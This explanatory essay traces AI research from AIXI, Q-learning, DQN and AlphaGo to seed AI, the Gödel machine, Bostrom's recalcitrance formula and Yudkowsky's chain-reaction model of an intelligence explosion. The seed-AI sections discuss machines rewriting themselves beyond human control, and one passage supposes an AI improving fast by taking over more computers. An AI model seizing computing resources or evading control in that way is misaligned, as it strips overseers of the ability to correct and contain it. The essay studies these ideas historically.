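The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current step and *m* is the last step of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that, given the agent's actions, would have produced everything the agent has seen so far and would go on to produce one particular future. Its length in bits is ℓ(*q*), and shorter programs count for more. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send next, and each "max" stands for the agent taking the best action available at that point. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest average.

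Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. If the 10-bit program is true, pressing button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. If the 12-bit program is true, A gives nothing and B gives 3. Looking one step ahead, AIXI expects 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from B, so it presses A. If A gives nothing, the 10-bit program no longer fits the history, and AIXI switches to B. AIXI learns only by discarding programs that have made a wrong prediction.

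Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate it. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires ruling out all the shorter ones. However long those programs run, some will not have stopped, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually stop with the right output or run forever. A computer can get closer and closer to AIXI's choice, but there is no way to tell when it has reached it. Even without this problem, looking ahead would take far too much computation. With four possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, the next 20 steps could go in 40²⁰, or about 10³², different ways.

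Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each *t* steps of computing time. There are about 2^*l* such programs, so every decision takes roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps. Even with a limit of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ × *t* steps.

More practical approximations followed. The best of them, according to Hutter, replaced the set of all programs with a method from data compression and examined only a sample of possible futures. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. In February 2012 he proposed moving on to the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s, writing that "it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn them all" by trial and error. After that would come modern virtual worlds, and finally selected real-world problems.

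DeepMind had begun to take much the same approach. Legg was already working there in 2011, when he and Veness tried to turn the formula into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). Both contributed to DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari games, which cites Legg and Hutter when it describes wide competence as a central goal of general AI.

### How an agent learns from reward

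DeepMind's Atari program used Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, rather than an approximation of AIXI. In Q-learning, the agent learns an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away is worth 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.42 now.

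After every action the agent corrects its estimate:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action there, and α is the step size. Suppose the agent had valued a move at 2. The move earns 1 point and leads to a situation whose best action the agent values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the move now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of the gap, from 2 to 2.35.

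This gradually solves the problem of assigning credit. Suppose an earlier move earns no points but leads to the situation where the 2.35 move is the best choice. The next time the agent makes that earlier move, it calculates 0.9 × 2.35 ≈ 2.1 and raises its estimate of the move's value from 0 to 0.21. With repetition, value spreads backwards from the points to the moves that made them possible. The agent needs no description of how the game works, and it never learns to predict the next screen.

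### Atari games from the screen alone

In a small game the agent can keep its estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each situation. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table, which would also have no useful estimates for screens the agent had not seen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network instead. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one estimate for each joystick action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the corrected value *r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′).

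In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon had already combined reinforcement learning with a small neural network and reached superhuman play at backgammon. Similar attempts at chess, Go and draughts were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Others found that a network trained this way could become unstable, its estimates growing without limit. Mnih and colleagues wondered whether twenty years of better hardware and deeper networks would make a difference.

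They also changed the training to keep it stable. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order gets many examples of one situation and loses what it learned about others. DQN stored up to a million frames of experience and trained on random samples of 32, a technique called experience replay. To try new things, it began by choosing every move at random and ended by choosing 10% of them at random. For each game, the program received only the picture, the score, the available actions and whether the game was over.

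The 2013 paper covered seven games. An expert human player, who practised each game for about two hours, provided scores for comparison. The last column gives the scores on a scale that DeepMind adopted two years later, where random play is 0% and the human player is 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN on the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
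| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN won easily at Breakout and Pong, which mostly require quick, accurate reactions. Mnih and colleagues attributed its weakness at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategies.

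In February 2015 *Nature* published a larger study, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games with the same network design and settings for all of them. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. To stabilise training further, they calculated the corrected values with a second copy of the network and updated that copy only occasionally, so that these values did not shift with every adjustment to the main network.

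The "human-level" in the paper's title meant reaching at least 75% of a professional tester's score on the 0–100% scale. DQN did this on 29 of the 49 games (59%) and outscored the testers on 47%. It found some impressive strategies, such as digging a tunnel through the side of the wall in Breakout so that the ball would bounce around behind it. At the bottom of the list was Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. If points came only after 20 correct choices among 18 actions, random play would find them about once in 10²⁵ attempts, and Q-learning has no reward to spread backwards until the first points arrive. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, dates success on a standard set of 57 Atari games to 2020, with a system that added a controller to adjust how the agent learned in each game.

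DQN was also less general than a person who plays 49 games. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each one, so the network that mastered Pong had no training on Breakout.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, too many for a program to look far ahead along every line of play. Expert judgment is also hard to write down as rules, because experts often cannot explain why a position is good. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to address both problems.

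A *policy network* suggested promising moves. It first learned to predict what strong players would do, from 30 million expert moves, by the Queensland Brain Institute's count, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a given position, so that the program could judge a position without playing the game to its end. A *tree search* combined them. It built up a tree of possible continuations, one at a time, and at each point followed the move with the highest total of

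average result so far + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much weight the search gives to exploration. Suppose *N* = 100 and *c* = 1. Move A has an average result of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 79 tries, so its total is 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/80 = 0.55. Move B has a lower average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 19 tries. Its total is 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.60, so the search explores B next. At the end of each line, the program combined the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout of the rest of the game, and used this to update the averages of the moves along that line. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most.

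AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind's 2016 paper on the program, by David Silver, Demis Hassabis and others, described defeating a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". People inclined to expect human-level AI soon found this an encouraging example of experts being too cautious.

AlphaGo still got much of its skill from human games. In October 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from the rules and random play. It also did without the fast playouts and handcrafted descriptions of the board, and it combined the policy and value networks into one.

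Its training repeated a simple cycle. In each position of a game against itself, the program ran a tree search guided by its current network and chose a move from the search's favourites. After the game, it trained the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Here *z* is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the result that the network had predicted. The second part compares the network's probability for each move, *p*, with π, the share of the search's tries that went to it. If the network gave a move 10% and the search, after looking ahead, gave it 40%, training pushes the network towards 40%. A better network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round.

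After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. After 40 days it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had defeated the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The three-day run alone used about a hundred times as many games as Lee was thought to have played in his life. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), took AlphaGo Zero's success as a sign that systems based on reinforcement learning could do much better than those relying on human expertise.

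The result strengthened one of the best arguments for this approach, which is that a system that learns from its own results isn't limited by human ability, while one that imitates people may have trouble surpassing them. In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, in a match while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's learned judgement more than made up for its smaller search.

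However, all three games suit this kind of learning unusually well. The program knows the rules exactly, so it can look ahead without error. It can play millions of games at no risk, and every game ends with a clear result. Few tasks outside games have all these features. AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise from random play also became evidence in the later dispute over how quickly AI might pass the human level.

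### From games to general ability

The programs that had come closest to the ideal by 2016 each lacked a different part of it. DQN could learn many games, but it had no memory beyond the last four frames and could not predict what its actions would lead to. AlphaGo could plan, but only because its programmers had supplied the rules. Neither could use what it had learned in one game to learn another faster. OpenAI responded by providing many more environments, while DeepMind also studied the brain for ideas about how to add the missing abilities.

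OpenAI released Gym, a free collection of training environments, in April 2016. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) explains that every environment works through the same few commands. The agent's program sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward and a signal of whether the episode is over. The collection included Atari games, Go, simulated robots and exercises such as adding long numbers, and a researcher could test one agent on all of them with little extra work. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes Gym's successor, calls Gym the standard interface of its decade.

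Brockman and colleagues wanted users to report both how quickly an agent learned and how well it finally performed. They reasoned that enough computation could raise almost any final score, so comparing final scores might only show who had the most computers. They admitted that agents had to solve each task from scratch, and hoped to add sequences of increasingly difficult tasks in which skills would carry over from one task to the next.

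Universe, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2016, was a much bigger step in the same direction. It let an agent use an ordinary computer as a person does, by looking at the screen's pixels and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It launched with more than a thousand games as well as web browsers, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) says that researchers could in principle use it to train a single agent on "any task a human can complete with a computer". According to Dice's *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016), OpenAI wanted an agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar and difficult environments quickly, which OpenAI thought would be "a major step towards general intelligence".

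In his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, inferred from the effort his colleagues had put into Universe that AI developers would now compete over environments and computation, and less over fixed datasets. The usual view was that data was the crucial input to AI. DeepMind seemed to be thinking along similar lines to Clark, since it opened its own three-dimensional training world to other researchers at about the same time, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, DeepMind Release Software Platforms To Train AI To Simulate Human Skills* reported. OpenAI later abandoned Universe.

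DeepMind's interest in the brain came partly from Hassabis, who had been a neuroscientist. In 2007 he and his colleagues had found that people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories, also had trouble imagining new experiences. This suggested that memory and imagination rely on some of the same brain processes. In the 2015 Atari paper, Mnih and colleagues noted that dopamine-releasing neurons produce signals much like the corrections in reinforcement learning, and likened experience replay to the way the hippocampus seems to replay recent events during rest.

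Hassabis and three co-authors set out the wider programme in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal Neuron in 2017. They argued that the brain could suggest new designs and also support existing ones, because a method that the brain turns out to use is a plausible part of a general intelligence. The programme had several lines of work:

- **Memory.** DeepMind's differentiable neural computer, published in 2016, combined a network with a separate store that it could learn to write to and read from. It could answer questions that required several steps, such as finding a route on the London Underground.
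- **Keeping old skills.** A network that trains on a new task usually loses its ability at the previous one. In the brain, the connections that a skill depends on seem to become harder to change. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation copied this by estimating how much each parameter mattered to the old task and penalising changes to the important ones. An agent trained this way could learn several Atari games in turn and remain reasonably good at the earlier ones.
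- **Imagination and planning.** In 2017 DeepMind researchers gave an agent a learned model of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which some mistakes are impossible to undo. The agent could try out moves in the model before making them in the game.

Adding these abilities would bring a practical agent closer to AIXI, which remembers its whole history, learns how its environment works and plans by comparing possible futures. The comparison with the brain is weaker evidence about how to build such an agent. Dopamine signals suggest that the brain uses something like reinforcement learning, but they don't show that reward alone could teach a person everything they know. Critics later argued that most of this knowledge has to come from prediction.

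Supporters of this view were much more definite about the method than the date. Hutter, citing Kurzweil, reported in 2012 that optimists expected a solution "within a couple of decades", but he thought the future rate of progress was "virtually impossible to predict". OpenAI's founders had also declined to name a year, so Legg's prediction of 2025 was unusually precise.

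## The case for a self-improving seed AI

AlphaGo Zero improved by adjusting the parameters of its network, while its search and learning method stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written them. Supporters of seed AI wanted a program that could rewrite those parts too.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last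 invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument has a gap, because a machine that designs better than any engineer might still improve itself only slightly, and its successor might improve itself even less. Whether the gains grow or shrink depends on how much harder each step is than the last.

Good's argument also starts from a machine far above human level, and he thought that designing one would require a better understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both. In 1950 Turing had suggested a more modest start, which was to program something like a child's mind and then teach it. He wanted a faster method than writing the whole intelligent program by hand, which he estimated sixty programmers might complete in fifty years if each wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and they never threw anything away. The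 computer scientist J. Storrs Hall quotes this estimate in a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI. By then, sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a program like the one Turing proposed could go on improving itself indefinitely.

### What the seed would contain

LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with inventing the term. In an early mailing-list message, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the overall design. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use its new intelligence to do so again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to invent nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule.

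He described how to build one in a series of long documents. Announcing *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, presented the theory for an academic collection. The theory divides a mind into five levels, each built from the one below:

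- **Code** is the lowest level and corresponds to neurons in a brain.
- **Sensory modalities** are systems like vision, which find edges and shapes in raw data. Yudkowsky wanted to give the seed an additional "codic" modality, a sense for the structure of programs.
- **Concepts** are reusable patterns drawn from experience, such as "red" or "repetition".
- **Thoughts** combine concepts, as in "this repetition is unnecessary".
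- **Deliberation** strings thoughts together to answer a question or reach a goal, such as making a program faster.

In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), Yudkowsky wanted the programmers first to get each part of the program working separately, then to get all the parts to produce one "choreographed" thought, with every step worked out in advance. This would show that the parts worked together, though the program would not yet have thought of anything for itself.

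In another mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that the ability to improve itself would take only 10% of the work of building a seed AI. General intelligence would take 80%, and making the AI "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards people, would take the other 10%.

Seed AI had one partial precedent, a program called Eurisko by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko applied rules of thumb and could also modify them. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, considered it the best existing example of a seed AI and credited it with promising results in areas from games to chip design. Three years later he acknowledged that these results were controversial and possibly a little exaggerated, and that hardly anyone had reused Eurisko's methods. Eurisko was weak evidence that a program could keep improving itself for long.

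### Why it could start below human level

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper explains the low starting point by comparing engineers with evolution. Evolution has no foresight, so a new feature of the brain could spread only if it was useful immediately. Our ancestors therefore acquired a lot of complicated, specialised machinery before general intelligence appeared. Engineers can plan ahead, so they can build a crude version of every necessary part, connect the parts into a complete but very stupid mind, and then use whatever intelligence it has to help build the rest.

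Even a stupid mind could help improve itself, because programming suits machines. Programmers rely on optimizing compilers, programs that make other programs run faster, because they are fast and tireless, even though they have no understanding of what those other programs are for. Yudkowsky thought a seed could apply the same persistence to more important parts of its own design. He compared human programmers to blind painters, since people have a sense for shapes and sounds but none for code. With a codic modality, or built-in sense for code, a seed might program better than humans while still being worse at most other things.

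A seed AI could also move to bigger computers. By Yudkowsky's figures, the brain area most associated with planning grew about sixfold, relative to what is normal for a primate, in roughly five million years of human evolution. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

Progress would be slow at first. The seed would begin with small parts of itself whose performance was easy to measure, and the programmers would do nearly all the important work. If the seed made its memory search faster, it could consider more changes to its planning in the same time, and one of those might improve its memory again. But these secondary gains would remain small if it could improve only a few small parts of itself. A much more important stage would begin if each round of improvements revealed enough new ones for the seed to continue without the programmers. Yudkowsky wrote that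 nobody had any idea where that point was, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

Yudkowsky called such a system "strongly" self-improving. Human knowledge has grown rapidly because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains making the discoveries have stayed about the same. In a seed AI, discoveries would also improve the mind that makes them. We can't tell from this difference alone how fast a seed AI would improve, and Yudkowsky warned that growth might be slower than exponential in the early stages.

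### Why they thought intelligence had to be understood first

Yudkowsky argued that a program would need substantial intelligence before it could begin recursive self-improvement. Without it, the program would remain an optimizing compiler forever, speeding up code without finding better designs. In his view, programmers therefore had to build a working mind first, and recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

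He also thought no simple principle would produce such a mind. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy" and kept searching for one process that explained all of intelligence, trying logic or neural networks or something else and giving up when it failed. He compared the parts of a mind to organs. Without a heart, an animal's whole body stops working, rather than just running a little slower. On this view, programmers have little chance of assembling a mind unless they know which parts it needs and what each part does for the others.

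Evolution is an obvious counterexample, since it produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Yudkowsky accepted this and allowed that a program might in theory do the same, although he saw no way to give the result human morals. Such a program would also need an enormous amount of trial and error. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites an estimate that evolution went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it reached humans. The claim that AI required understanding therefore assumed that no blind search could succeed with less trial and error, which nobody had shown.

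Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger recalled the reasoning in 2022 in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They wrote that neither deep learning nor anything else worked very well in 2003, so it was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could make progress. Once they did, they could build a "simple, small, clean" AI and let it do the rest. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper supports only part of this recollection, because he expected an AI to be less messy than a brain but of roughly the same order of complexity.

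A preference for clean designs also made neural networks look like a poor starting point. One version of the LessWrong article suggests that self-improvement may be much harder for a neural network than for a system built for the purpose. A network's abilities are spread over a great many unlabelled numbers, and reading them does not show what any of them does.

### The Gödel machine

The most precise design for a self-improving program came from the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the Swiss AI laboratory where Hutter supervised Legg. His 2003 paper *Gödel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to Gödel's method of writing mathematical statements about the system that proves them.

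A Gödel machine has two parts at the start. One part acts in the world and collects reward, and can use any method, including Hutter's computable version of AIXI. The other part searches for proofs. The machine also stores a set of axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its environment, and the total reward it is trying to obtain. It then works as follows:

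1. The proof searcher considers a candidate rewrite, which may change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.
2. It tries to prove from the axioms that making this change now would lead to more expected reward, over the rest of the machine's life, than leaving the code alone for the moment.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the change and continues with the new code. If it doesn't, the search goes on.

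Suppose the current code earns one point every ten steps. A rewrite would take 100 steps to install and then earn one point every five steps. With 1,000 steps left, keeping the old code would bring 100 points, while switching would leave 900 steps after installation and bring 180. With 150 steps left, the old code would bring 15 points and the new code 10, so the machine should not switch.

The real comparison is harder because a machine that leaves its code alone also keeps searching and might soon find a better change, which the proof has to take into account. Schmidhuber could therefore show that if the axioms are sound, the machine never makes a change when waiting for a better one would have been wiser. This guarantee covers only changes the machine can prove to be good. Gödel's theorem implies that some useful rewrites may have no such proof, so the machine will never make them.

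No practical version followed, partly because the search is so large. If every line of a proof could continue in ten ways, a particular 50-line proof would be one of 10⁵⁰ possibilities. Schmidhuber's method divides its time among possible proofs efficiently only if you ignore a constant factor, which can be astronomically large.

The axioms are a greater obstacle. A programmer can write down the rules of Go, but nobody can describe a kitchen or a stock market precisely enough to prove that a change to a program will make it perform better there. Improvements in machine learning don't come with such proofs either. The team that won the 2015 ImageNet contest trained its very deep networks and counted their errors to find out that they were more accurate.

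*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff, described a further difficulty. If the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, the original must prove that whatever its successor proves is true. When both use the same axioms, the original has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself in general. A successor with weaker axioms avoids the problem, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying program from 2025, took its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced the proof with tests of whether each change helped.

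### Bostrom's formula

Schmidhuber's machine would know that each change was an improvement, but not how quickly the improvements would come. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply the effort. As the system improves, it contributes more, until it supplies most of the effort itself. Bostrom called this point the crossover.

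Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system's intelligence *I* is 1 at the crossover and recalcitrance is 10, with time in years. From then on, the system supplies all the effort, and its effort equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is *I* / 10, which gives exponential growth. If a smarter system finds further improvements easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 10 / *I*, the rate is *I*² / 10. If the easy improvements come first, so that recalcitrance rises as 10 × *I*, the extra intelligence and difficulty cancel out and the rate stays at 1/10.

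| Intelligence reaches | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 4 | 13.9 years | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| 8 | 20.8 years | 8.8 years | 70 years |
| 16 | 27.7 years | 9.4 years | 150 years |

The middle case reaches infinity after ten years. No real machine could do that, so either recalcitrance would stop falling or the system would run out of hardware. In the last case the system improves itself forever without anything like an explosion. If recalcitrance rose even faster, progress would slow down.

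Bostrom suspected that an AI system might be easy to improve once it was near the human level. It could run on more computers and quickly read much of what people have written. These are reasons to expect a burst of progress, but the burst may not last, since the system would gain little from reading the same material again.

The formula is best understood as a way to organise the disagreement, because anyone who expects slow progress can express that view as high recalcitrance without contradicting it. It also assumes that intelligence has a natural unit, which nobody has found. On a scale where each doubling adds one point, the exponential growth in the table becomes a steady rise of one point every 6.9 years.

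### The chain-reaction argument

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky described the same uncertainty with an example from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split further atoms. What happens next depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

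To apply this to AI, suppose that each improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then produces

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

improvements in total. For *k* below 1 this sum never exceeds 1 / (1 − *k*), so with *k* = 0.9 it approaches 10. For *k* = 1.1 it has no limit. The table counts the initial improvement as the first round.

| Rounds | Total for *k* = 0.9 | Total for *k* = 1 | Total for *k* = 1.1 |
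|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

Two systems could therefore look similar for several rounds and end up very different. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories will improve slowly even with *k* above 1, while one that can rewrite its software or take over more computers could improve quickly.

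Yudkowsky used the uranium example to compare three views of self-improvement, without claiming that minds behave like uranium. On the first view, *k* is well below 1 and self-improvement fizzles out, because many problems in computer science require exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. If ten times more work brings one step of progress, a million times more might bring only six. On the second, *k* is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up economic growth without any one system racing ahead. He took this to be roughly the economist Robin Hanson's position. Yudkowsky himself thought *k* would be well above 1.

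Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. If every gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. He called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It concerns how hard the steps were for natural selection, and engineers may find different steps hard. It also relies on a single line of descent, which had to succeed for anyone to be here to study it.

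*k* could also change over time. If it were 1.1 for the first 20 steps and 0.9 from then on, the total would level off at about 125 improvements, which might be a huge change or a modest one, depending on the size of each improvement. So a measurement of *k* above 1 would show only that growth had started, not how far it would go.

Yudkowsky thought the process could begin well before AI reached the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine. If any system could start it, one as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but much faster and able to work on many problems at once, should certainly be able to, while an improved optimizing compiler almost certainly could not. His best guess was that the required capability lay between the two, mostly because so little was known.

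### Three claims and their dates

People who discussed seed AI often combined three separate claims. The first was that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself and far surpass people. The second was that a system designed to improve itself would be the first to reach human level. The third, which some added, was that all this would happen soon. Each claim can be true without the others. For instance, people could build human-level AI by some other method, and that AI might then improve itself rapidly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Singularity Institute, described roughly this sequence, with an intelligence explosion shortly after human-level AI.

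Soares and Bensinger wrote that the Institute talked about self-improvement around 2008 mainly to show that AI could far exceed people, which many then denied. They agreed that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's leading guess about how such AI would arrive. A reader replied that this understated the Institute's plans, which had included building a seed AI. The early documents support the reader. In 1999 Yudkowsky proposed an institute to fund the development of a seed AI, and in 2002 he wrote that he was pursuing general intelligence "as a means to seed AI". By 2022, Soares and Bensinger thought that people might reach human-level AI before much self-improvement happened.

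Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to *I. J. Good*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online collection of failed predictions.

Yudkowsky's first dates for seed AI were targets. *The Plan to Singularity* aimed to complete one by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that somebody would develop nanotechnology first and use it in a war that might destroy humanity. He said that 2010 was not the most likely date. By 2001, if the quotation in Boys Who Cried AI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* is accurate, he had made a forecast, guessing that the final stage of seed AI would begin between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

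He soon became more cautious. In his 2002 paper he gave no year and defended the project "whether AI is held to be five years away or fifty". Muehlhauser and Salamon said only that human-level AI might arrive this century.

In 2013 Yudkowsky refused to name even a decade: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He pointed to Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which supercomputers had matched by 2008 without becoming intelligent. Hardware might improve predictably, but nobody knew how much computing power human-level AI would need. Yudkowsky still estimated probabilities, though. His median date was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's narrow forecast in 2009, and the two were trying to work out why they differed.

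Bostrom did not commit to a year either. In *Superintelligence* he reported surveys in which experts gave human-level machine intelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2075, and said they had put too little probability on later dates.

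## The case for scaling up neural networks, and the arrival of the transformer

Supporters of seed AI thought people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Researchers who believed in scaling hoped to skip much of that work by training much larger versions of fairly simple neural networks on far more data.

### Sutskever's argument from fast perception

Sutskever made an early version of the case while he worked at Google. People can recognise a face or a spoken word in about a tenth of a second. A neuron can fire roughly a hundred times a second, so the brain has time for only about ten consecutive steps, though many neurons may work in parallel at each one. He argued that a large enough network with ten layers, which also performs ten steps, should manage the same task. In an interview published as O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*,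 Sutskever called this an old argument and recalled that it had motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky on image recognition, which led to AlexNet. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, he and a fellow speaker expected large ten-layer networks to match people at any perception task that takes 0.1 second. They admitted that the excitement about deep learning rested on experimental results and not much theory.

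The argument shows at most that suitable parameters exist, and training still has to find them. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, 2014) extended the approach to sentences. One recurrent network converted an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second generated a French translation from that list. The paper also makes the bold claim that if some setting of a large network's parameters would give good results, and the labelled examples contain enough information to determine it, ordinary training will find it. When Sutskever presented the work in Montreal that December, he told the audience that a big dataset and a very big network guaranteed success.

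Nobody had proved this, and in principle training can get stuck on poor parameters. The claim generalised from networks like AlexNet, which had kept working as they grew. Translation also went beyond the original argument, since nobody translates a long sentence in a tenth of a second. But if the claim held for sentences, it would cover far more than perception, because people can express many tasks as turning one piece of text into another.

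In the draft on why deep learning came as a surprise, gwern used Sutton's point that built-in expert knowledge gives an early advantage to explain why so few people had taken such ideas seriously. General methods look worst while computers are slow, so few people work on them, and they keep looking bad. Somebody with the right techniques could have produced impressive results years earlier on a supercomputer, but finding those techniques took many failed attempts, which nobody would pay for until graphics chips made them cheap. This is a plausible account of neural networks, but someone could defend any unsuccessful method the same way, so it doesn't help predict which method will succeed next.

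### Two results from 2017

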